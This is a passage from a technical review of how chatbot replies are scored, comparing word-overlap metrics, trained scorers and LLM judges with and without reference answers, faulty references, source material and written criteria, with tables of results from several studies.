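Three people rated each reply for coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. The table shows the Pearson correlation with their ratings, averaged over the four qualities. Vicuna-13B is an open language model used as a second judge.

| Replies | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 | Vicuna-13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KdConv-ADV, closed-ended | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
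| KdConv-ADV, open-ended | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| KdConv-ADV, all | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| DSTC7-ADV, original answers | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| DSTC7-ADV, reversed answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| DSTC7-ADV, all | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Much of BLEU-3's 0.90 comes from how the researchers chose the replies, so it is weak evidence that word overlap detects false facts. They kept false replies that shared few words with the reference, and such replies were bound to get low BLEU scores. A false reply that shares most of its words with the reference can score higher than a true one. In English translation, the reference is "Tokyo, Japan. When is his birthday?" A reply that changes only Tokyo to Osaka has a BLEU-3 of (5/6 · 4/5 · 3/4)^(1/3) = 0.79, while the true reply "He's from Tokyo" gets zero.

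The replies scored for each turn probably included the reference itself, which matches itself perfectly. This would explain how the correlation could be so high even though the other replies were all false and should have had similarly low ratings. The paper counts four replies per turn, although the researchers selected only three, and it also shows ChatGPT's scores for the reference.

The rank correlations support this explanation. A measure that put the copies of the reference, a quarter of all replies, at the top and ordered the false ones at random would have a Spearman correlation of 0.56. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the copies would average 0.875 and the false replies 0.375, so the variance between the two groups would be 0.25 · 0.375² + 0.75 · 0.125² = 0.047. Dividing this by the total variance of the ranks, 1/12, gives 0.56. BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore had correlations of 0.54 to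 0.55. BLEU-3 had 0.69, but many false replies probably tied at zero on BLEU-3, and such ties can raise the correlation to 0.75. These measures may therefore have done little more than recognise copies of the right answer.

ChatGPT's 0.08 is a worse result if the copies were included, because ChatGPT then seldom rated the true answer clearly above the false ones. The low correlations on open-ended turns are less informative because all of those replies were meant to be good, which left little difference in quality for any scorer to detect.

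Liu and colleagues analyzed the original and reversed answers in DSTC7-ADV both together and separately. ChatGPT's correlation for all replies, 0.39, is higher than for either half alone, so much of it must come from rating the original answers above the reversed ones. But the scores could be close, as when ChatGPT gave a consistency score of 1.0 to the true answer, that there is only one person in the video, and 0.9 to the false answer, that there are two. Correlation does not measure the size of this gap, but a developer who rejects replies scoring below 0.5 would accept the false answer. Reversing the answers also produced clumsy sentences, such as "there is only two persons in this video", so part of the drop in score may be a penalty for bad grammar.

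ChatGPT received the facts only on DSTC7-ADV, where a description of the video came before the conversation. Liu and colleagues attribute its better result on that set to the description. This is plausible, because nobody can tell from a question alone how many people appear in a video. However, the two sets also differ in language and in the kind of error, and Liu and colleagues do not report scores for the same replies with and without the facts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 compare scores for the same replies with and without reference answers.

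The judges are models from 2023. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5, and the open models had at most 13 billion parameters. A current model would probably reject all three false birthplaces for Miyazaki, but it would still need the description to know what happens in the video.

### When a reference helped in dialogue

Liu and colleagues conclude that reference-based measures are still a good choice for tasks such as translation, where right answers vary little. In *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of scorer on summarization, turning structured data into sentences, and dialogue. Their reference-free scorers were UniEval, GPTScore and BARTScore, the last two of which use the probability that a language model gives to the text. All three ran on small, older models (GPT-2 for GPTScore), so the results do not carry over to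 prompted LLM judges.

The reference-free scorers clearly won on summaries. For the coherence of summaries in the Newsroom collection, Spearman's correlation with human ratings was 0.62 for BARTScore and 0.22 for BERTScore. Their lead was smaller on structured data. In dialogue, only UniEval kept up with the best reference-based measure:

| Scorer | Uses a reference | PersonaChat, coherence | TopicalChat, coherence | PersonaChat, fluency | TopicalChat, fluency |
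|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTScore | no | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| BARTScore | no | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| UniEval | no | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| METEOR | yes | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

UniEval's overall score did better on fluency than its separate fluency score, reaching 0.37 on PersonaChat and 0.40 on TopicalChat. Each collection has only a few hundred replies, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

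Sheng and colleagues suggest that a reference-free scorer must infer the range of good answers from its underlying model, and that conversational replies are too varied for the model to cover. But this variety is also a problem when scoring against a single reference. A more specific reason may be that GPTScore and BARTScore give higher scores to more probable text. A good summary is fairly predictable from its article, whereas the most probable reply in a conversation is often generic. A reference-free scorer also has the source material when it scores a summary, an advantage it may not have in dialogue.

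Another test on summaries shows that a similarity measure can miss most changes in sentence order. Researchers reordered the sentences in summaries from the SummEval collection and counted how often each score fell. GPTScore fell in 85% of cases, BERTScore in 68%, ROUGE in 10% and BLEU in 2%. Moving whole sentences leaves nearly all the short word sequences intact, so there was almost no change for ROUGE and BLEU to detect.

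For dialogue, Sheng and colleagues recommend BERTScore or UniEval, depending on whether references are available. For a new task, they suggest testing the scorer on 50 human-rated texts and treating a correlation above 0.3 as a sign of moderate agreement. But a correlation measured on only 50 texts can vary a lot by chance. When they drew repeated samples of 50 from PersonaChat, UniEval's correlation for coherence averaged 0.22 or 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so it would exceed 0.3 in about one trial in four. A developer would also have to read individual replies to find which errors the scorer misses.

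### Testing one error at a time

A more direct method is to damage good texts in one specific way and see whether their scores fall. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did this with 25 scorers on six tasks, including dialogue. Fifteen annotators judged how serious each kind of damage was. With all scores between 0 and 1, the researchers calculated

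deviation = (h′ − h) − (f′ − f)

where h and f are the human and automatic scores of the original, and h′ and f′ those of the damaged version. If the human score falls from 1 to 0.2 and the automatic one from 0.95 to 0.90, the deviation is −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. A deviation of zero means that the scorer reacted as strongly as people did.

No scorer gave lower scores to generic dialogue replies such as "ok" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" This is surprising for scorers trained with negative sampling, because their ideal score is lower for replies that are common across contexts. The training data may partly explain this. For example, DEB's random negatives excluded short generic replies.

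In translation, scores from BERTScore and two similar measures hardly changed when a "not" was added or when names and numbers were changed. This fault would matter just as much in answers to factual questions. BERTScore also gave correct paraphrases the same score as the original text, as it should. However, its scores vary little in general, which may explain both results.

LLM judges without a reference also missed many errors in 2023. When Zhang and colleagues replaced good replies with random ones, PaLM 2 caught 62% of them, ChatGPT 39% and the open model Baize 4%. PaLM 2 caught 39% of replies with a changed name, and ChatGPT caught 16%. The test was strict because an error counted as caught only if the score fell by a set margin. Vasselli and colleagues required no margin, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

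The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. In the last row, unlike the others, the error would be to reject the reply. Most of the figures for LLM judges are from 2023 and probably underestimate current models.

| Reply | Similarity to a reference | Scorer trained with negative sampling | LLM judge without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | Sometimes detected: METEOR and BERTScore did best on Twitter, where simple systems wrote the replies (*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*) | Usually detected: DEB was 88% accurate with random wrong replies, but 67% with adversarial ones | Unreliable: PaLM 2 caught 62% and ChatGPT 39% (Zhang and colleagues) |
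| Generic | Missed in the checklist tests (Sai and colleagues) | Missed in the same tests, although the ideal score penalizes such replies | Mixed: PaLM 2 marked down 43% of dull replies as less interesting and ChatGPT 11% (Zhang and colleagues), but GPT-4o rarely failed on a fixed phrase (Vasselli and colleagues) |
| Contradicts the context | Detectable only if the reference repeats the point, because the context is not an input | Perhaps, with suitable negatives: rule-based edits, including an added "not", raised the correlation with ratings from 0.31 to 0.39 (Gupta and colleagues) | Unreliable: PaLM 2 caught 53% and ChatGPT 10% (Zhang and colleagues) |
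| False fact | Detectable only if the reference states the fact, and word overlap is a poor check: BLEU-1 averaged 0.14 for false replies and 0.16 for good ones on KdConv-ADV | Mostly missed: DRE's small scorer gave 3.4 out of 5 to a reply that placed the Great Wall in Paris, and 3.7 to a sensible one (Zhao and colleagues) | Detectable only if the judge knows the fact: ChatGPT gave all three false birthplaces 1.0 for consistency (Liu and colleagues) |
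| Negated copy of a true answer | Missed: BLEU-1 averaged 0.28, against 0.32 for the true answers on DSTC7-ADV | No direct test, and impossible if the context lacks the fact | Partly detected when the judge had the facts: ChatGPT's correlation was 0.39, but some false answers still scored 0.9 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Good but different from the reference | Word overlap scores it low, while BERTScore kept its score in the checklist tests (Sai and colleagues) | Usually accepted: DEB accepted 88% of good replies on DailyDialog++ | Usually accepted: GPT-4 accepted 80% on the same set (Zhao and colleagues) |

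## Language models scoring a reply with a reference in view

An LLM judge given the conversation alone can reject a false answer only if the model has learned the true one. When a developer has a reference, adding it to the prompt supplies that information. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found that judges may still ignore the reference or rely on it too much.

### How a reference enters the prompt

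*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. For a single answer, it contains an instruction, the question, the reference and the answer to be graded. The instruction states that the reference is always correct and requires the judge to compare the answer with it, identify mistakes and give a final verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". For an answer from the second turn of a conversation, the prompt shows both questions with their reference answers, followed by the conversation as it happened.

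A language model given the reference produces a score of the form s(context, reply, reference), as RADE does, but the developer doesn't have to train anything. The model can compare meanings instead of words and use the question to work out which part of the reference matters. The human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2024) followed rules that illustrate this kind of comparison and order answers quite differently from BLEU-1. If the reference is "December 20", the answer "December" is wrong because it is incomplete, but correct extra details and polite padding do no harm.

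| Answer | Correct under the rules? | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "December" | no | 0.37 |
| "December 21" | no | 0.50 |
| "December 20, in Paris" | yes | 0.50 |
| "Thanks for asking this question! The correct answer is: December 20" | yes | 0.18 |

Longer answers leave even more room for different wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, therefore uses LLM judges that read the case, a reference solution and the essay. To check the judges' scale, *GPBam* also has them score three texts for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A developer could check a dialogue judge in the same way, using the reference reply, a reply from another conversation and a repetition of the user's last line.

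Krumdick and colleagues compared LLM judges with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and cosine similarity between text vectors, all of which used the same human references. Each had to pick the correct answer from a pair. Even the worst judge did better with a human reference than the best of these measures. Without a reference, some judges did no better than the word-overlap measures.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

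The questions in this study have definite answers that are hard to work out. Financial professionals wrote 80 two-turn conversations, spending about an hour on each question and its answer. In one, a businesswoman leases telephones for two years from April 2023. She pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. A judge that hasn't done this calculation might accept $3,000, the amount she paid that year.

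The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn conversations. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers could check whether each judge's verdicts were worse on the questions it had got wrong itself.

The table uses the April 2026 version of the paper. It gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human annotators when the judge graded one answer at a time. "Own" means the judge used its own answer as the reference.

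| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

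On questions a judge had answered wrongly, its agreement with the annotators was close to chance unless it had a human reference. With one, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.81. The confidence intervals for these questions are as wide as ±0.15, but the gains are much larger. When GPT-4o instead chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.83 with a human reference, and 0.16 with its own wrong answer as the reference.

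GPT-4o's kappa with human references is higher on the questions it got wrong, which may be because kappa also depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose a judge agrees with the annotators on 90% of answers. If half the answers are correct, agreement by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If 90% are correct, agreement by chance is 82% and kappa is only 0.44. Questions that GPT-4o could answer were probably easier for the other models too, so most of the answers to them would be correct. It is therefore safer to compare columns within each half of the table than to compare the two halves.

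A good reference can also make up for a weaker model. Across all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, and GPT-4o without references had 0.47. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had reported the same effect for factual questions, where models that first answered wrongly could still judge other answers correctly once they had the reference. It found no significant bias towards a judge's own outputs, while Krumdick and colleagues found that human references reduced this bias without removing it.

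#### Faulty references

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer drops a minus sign and gives the area as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that trusts it will reject every correct answer.

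To measure the damage, the researchers edited human references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong answer. They also tried references taken from other questions and answers by GPT-4o that experts had marked correct. Across the five judges, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the results were as follows:

| Reference | Kappa with the annotators |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 |
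| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From another question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was far worse than none, because the judges rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. An irrelevant reference did little harm. The checked answers from GPT-4o came close to the human references, so experts may be able to save time by checking machine-written references instead of writing their own. The errors in MT-Bench show that this checking is still necessary.

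#### Generous verdicts without a reference

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference, they tended to err by accepting wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgements on the subset that people had annotated.

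Girrbach and colleagues found that scores bunch near the top of the scale, and they suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation. This bias will make a weak chatbot look better than it is. Kranti and Vajjala recommend that developers compare a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using the judge without references. Developers then need references for only part of the test set.

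### Telling the judge how to use the reference

The finance questions have one right answer, so the judge only needs to check whether an answer agrees with the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied requests that can have many good answers. They took pairs of outputs from five datasets, where people had marked the better output in each pair, and measured how often a judge chose the same one. Eleven open models served as judges, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

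The table compares prompts with and without a reference, and its figures are percentages. Two earlier studies, LLMBar and HREF, each supplied test data and a pair of prompts. Shi and colleagues wrote the last three prompts.

| Prompt | Reference | Average over five datasets | Adversarial pairs | MT-Bench conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | no | 72.3 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 70.2 |
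| LLMBar | yes | 74.0 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| HREF | no | 72.5 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 70.8 |
| HREF | yes | 74.8 | 62.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 |
| New reference-free prompt | no | 73.7 | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.0 |
| RefMatch | yes | 77.7 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 72.9 |
| RefEval | yes | 79.1 | 74.9 | 76.7 | 74.5 |

The earlier prompts included the reference but little guidance on how to use it, and they gained only about two points. RefEval adds instructions for the judge to check each output's facts against the reference, consider how closely the output matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. Accuracy was 79.1% with these instructions, compared with 73.7% for the researchers' own reference-free prompt.

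That 5.4-point gain comes from the reference and the instructions together. Comparison with the earlier reference prompts suggests that most of it comes from the instructions, but those prompts also differ from RefEval in other ways. The cleanest test would have been RefEval with only the advice about the reference removed.

Weaker judges gained the most from a reference. RefEval raised Llama 3 8B from 72.3% with the new reference-free prompt to 77.5%, but it raised Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse. This would make sense if the reference mainly supplied knowledge that the smaller models lacked. Human-edited references also improved the strongest judges in a smaller test on the adversarial pairs.

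The MT-Bench results matter most for dialogue, and they are the least encouraging. HREF's reference-free prompt reached 76.5%, only 0.2 points below RefEval. The large gains came on the other datasets, especially the adversarial pairs.

RefEval's instructions could also lead to poor judgments of casual conversation. Suppose a friend asks "How was your weekend?" and the reference is "Good, thanks. I went hiking." The reply "Lovely, my sister came to stay. How was yours?" may be better, but it doesn't match the reference and goes beyond it. RefMatch is riskier still, because its instructions are only to pick the output more similar to the reference.

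#### Using the judge to train a model

Shi and colleagues also used the judge for training. They had the model DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 instructions, for about $40, and trained two smaller models to imitate those references. Each smaller model then wrote five answers to every instruction and compared all ten pairs, with the reference in the prompt. The answers with the best and worst average results became a training pair.

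A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer y₊ more likely relative to the worse answer y₋. For an instruction x, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)] − β log[p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the same model before this stage, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from p₀. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63.

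The next table shows results on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. All rows but the first add DPO to the imitation stage and differ only in how the training pairs were chosen. ArmoRM is a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

| How the pairs were chosen | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, Arena-Hard |
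|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE with the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore with the reference | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

In every column, judging without a reference worked better than measuring similarity to one, and giving the judge the reference added 2 to 6 points. How the scorer used a reference therefore mattered more here than having one. The reference helped most on coding and maths, and for Qwen it made less difference on creative tasks.

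The models that judged the benchmark answers were different from the ones that chose the training pairs, so the gains are less likely to come from exploiting one judge's quirks. But people did not rate the trained models' answers, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that language models share.

#### References adapted to the reply

Another approach is to adapt the reference to the reply. In *RevisEval* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues have a language model revise the reply being scored and use the revised version as the reference. A better reply needs fewer changes, so it is closer to its revision.

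This solves the problem with the recorded refusal in the movie example. If the reply is "Sure, what's on?", the model might revise it to "Sure, what's on tonight?" The reply's BLEU-1 against this revision would be 0.72, compared with zero against the refusal. The irrelevant reply "My brother plays the drums" would need a complete rewrite, so it would still score about zero.

The revised reply contains only what the model knew or read in the prompt, so a wrong start time would probably remain after the revision. An adapted reference can therefore allow for different good replies on open-ended turns, but it cannot supply the missing fact on a closed-ended one.

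### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference may also contradict what the judge model learned in training, whether or not what it learned is correct. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing the correct references for factual questions from four datasets with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They then wrote one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the replacement.

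The judge had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference in the prompt, so replacing the reference reverses the correct verdicts. A judge that follows the reference scores 100% in both conditions. One that relies only on its own correct knowledge scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the replacements, and one that rejects every answer scores 50% in both.

The table shows the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, that each of six judges had on any of the four datasets.

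| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

The judges most often rejected an answer that agreed with the replaced reference. On science questions with random replacements, Llama 3.3 70B was right only 36% of the time, well below what it would have scored by rejecting everything. Plausible errors, the kind that real references are likely to contain, caused much smaller drops, so the first column overstates the usual risk.

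Other tests suggest that the judge's own beliefs cause the problem. When the replacement matched those beliefs, accuracy hardly changed. The problem was worse when the replacement was a famous person and milder for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about.

Neither larger models nor different prompts solved the problem. For random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the drop for plausible replacements, from 22.0 to 17.8. GPT-5 barely changed in any condition. Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges, and newer models may well behave more like GPT-5 than like GPT-4o.

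Krumdick and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their judges often rejected correct answers because the reference was wrong. The questions probably explain the difference. A model may reliably identify who kept goal for a famous team but not how to enter a lease in the accounts, so it may be less likely to reject a reference with a plausible mistake on the harder question. Even on harder questions, GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. In one case, the edited reference confused two kinds of retirement product, and GPT-4o identified the error and accepted the correct answer.

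It is useful for a judge model to overrule a reference that is wrong, but harmful when the reference contains newer or more specific information than the judge has. A developer can't tell which has happened from a verdict of "incorrect" alone. The developer would find many of these cases by reading the judge's explanations for a sample of answers that it rejected even though they closely matched the reference.

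In conversation, the reference often contains facts that weren't in the model's training data, such as when tonight's film starts at a particular cinema. The model should therefore be unlikely to reject them. This is an inference from the results on changing facts, because Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and say that dialogue remains an open question.

### A reference is not source material

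A cinema's programme shows which start times are true, while a reference shows one acceptable reply. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at the evaluation company Hosho, compared the two kinds of information directly in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They asked a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find errors in news summaries, with the original article, a correct human summary, both or neither in its prompt. They ran a similar test on questions with one correct answer, using a passage of supporting knowledge in place of the article.

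Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors that the judge flags and the share of correct items that it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. The last figure in the table combines the result for the source with the reported gain from adding a reference.

| The judge also sees | Summaries, balanced accuracy | Summaries, correct sentences flagged as wrong | Single-answer questions, balanced accuracy |
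|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| Source material | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% | 0.903 |

When the judge was given the article, it stopped flagging most of the correct sentences. Adding a correct summary as a reference undid much of that gain, even though the article was still in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues suggest that two good summaries can select different facts, so the judge marks a sentence as an error when the reference leaves out what it reports. They also suspect that a judge tends to compare two short texts rather than search a long article, but they did not test this.

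On the single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference than with the knowledge passage. This is partly because a correct answer repeats the reference, so it is hard to reject. But the judge also caught more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, though it held up in two repeat runs. The question-answering test was exploratory. The judge's task also matters. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, RefEval improved the choice between two summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%. A reference may help a judge recognize the better summary overall but mislead it about whether each sentence is supported.

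Suppose a hotel chatbot has a document with the pool's opening hours and rules, and the recorded reply mentions only the hours. Another reply correctly says that guests must shower first. A judge given only the recorded reply may treat the shower rule as invented, but one given the document can confirm it. The judge doesn't need much of the source text. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on answers that an assistant had written from retrieved passages, giving it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the material. The judge found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had all of the material, though it raised slightly more false alarms.

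Missing source material can do more damage when a chatbot revises its replies on the judge's advice. Kumar and colleagues tried this with factual questions, giving the judge the question but not the supporting knowledge, and the answers were worse after one round of revision. A judge that rejects true answers may lead the chatbot to replace them with false ones.

### How much of the evidence comes from dialogue

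Few of these experiments scored replies in ordinary conversation. Krumdick and colleagues used two-turn conversations, but the questions were closed-ended, like those in an exam. Shi and colleagues included MT-Bench, where using a reference barely improved on the best reference-free prompt. Lee and colleagues used single factual questions.

Kumar and colleagues included a dialogue dataset in which the judge had to spot false statements, but they reported only the effect of source material on it, not the effect of a reference. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 when the judge was given the source material, a much smaller gain than on the news summaries. Good source material may therefore not be enough if the judge has trouble applying it to a conversation.

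The evidence is strongest for closed-ended turns, where scoring a reply is nearly the same task as scoring an answer to a question. For an open-ended turn, such as an invitation to the cinema, the best available evidence is indirect and comes from summarization. A correct reference summary misled the judge because other correct summaries were possible, and a recorded refusal of the invitation could mislead it in the same way.

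### Written criteria

Many turns have both a closed-ended and an open-ended part. Suppose a friend asks, "When does the film start, and shall we eat first?" and the reference is "At eight. Let's eat afterwards." The start time is fixed, but either answer about dinner is fine. The reply "At eight, and yes, I'm starving" is therefore good, even though it contradicts the reference about dinner. "At nine. Let's eat afterwards" is a bad reply because it gets the time wrong, although it shares four of its five words with the reference.

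Instead of a model reply, a developer can write down what a good one must do:

- It says that the film starts at eight.
- It says whether to eat first, with either answer acceptable.

The good reply meets both criteria and the bad one fails the first. Like a reference, the list of criteria contains the missing fact, but it leaves the speaker free to choose when to eat. The list still has to allow for every acceptable reply, and "I'm not sure, let me check" fails both criteria as written, even if it is honest.

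HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot replies about health, uses checklists of this kind. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several judges on HealthBench and on chemistry answers with separate checks for each question. For dialogue, they used samples from the FED and USR collections and wrote criteria for the general qualities of a reply that people had rated, not for facts specific to one conversation.

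The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the human ones. For FED and USR, a match means that the judge's rating equals the rounded average of the human ratings. The last row compares one human rater with the average of the others.

| Judge | HealthBench | FED, single replies | FED, whole conversations | USR, TopicalChat | USR, PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 58% | 47% | 63% | 61% |
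| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 61% | 57% | 66% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 60% | 47% | 59% | 58% |
| One human rater | – | 64% | 65% | 62% | 73% |

On single FED replies and on TopicalChat, the judges came close to a human rater or matched one. They did clearly worse on PersonaChat and on whole conversations. The judges were recent models from their vendors' cheaper tiers, but more expensive models from the same vendors repeated many of the same errors.

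On all four dialogue sets, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. The judges included Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which for whole FED conversations averaged 0.61 between judges and 0.35 between judges and people. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time.

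A majority vote among such judges will therefore correct fewer mistakes than a developer might hope. Some of the shared errors may come from the criteria, because the human raters worked from each collection's original instructions instead. The study didn't test the same judges with a reference or without the criteria, so it doesn't show how much written criteria improve on either.

### Small models that compare two texts

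A judge that only has to compare an answer with a known one may not need to be a large language model. BERT-as-a-Judge is a small model trained for this purpose. Such a model takes little compute to run and can learn that "At eight" and "It's the 8 p.m. showing" mean the same, which BLEU cannot. Training for the task matters, because general-purpose text vectors that Krumdick and colleagues tried did worse than every LLM judge given a human reference.

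Kumar and colleagues tested a small entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, on a similar task with source material in place of a reference. They used it to compare each claim in an answer with the sentences of its source. On answers written from retrieved passages, the model found 93% of the errors, compared with 92% for the LLM judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. On news summaries, which often rephrase the article, its balanced accuracy was only 0.522, close to guessing.

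Even a perfect matcher would be reliable only on closed-ended turns, because a good reply to a movie invitation may contradict the reference.
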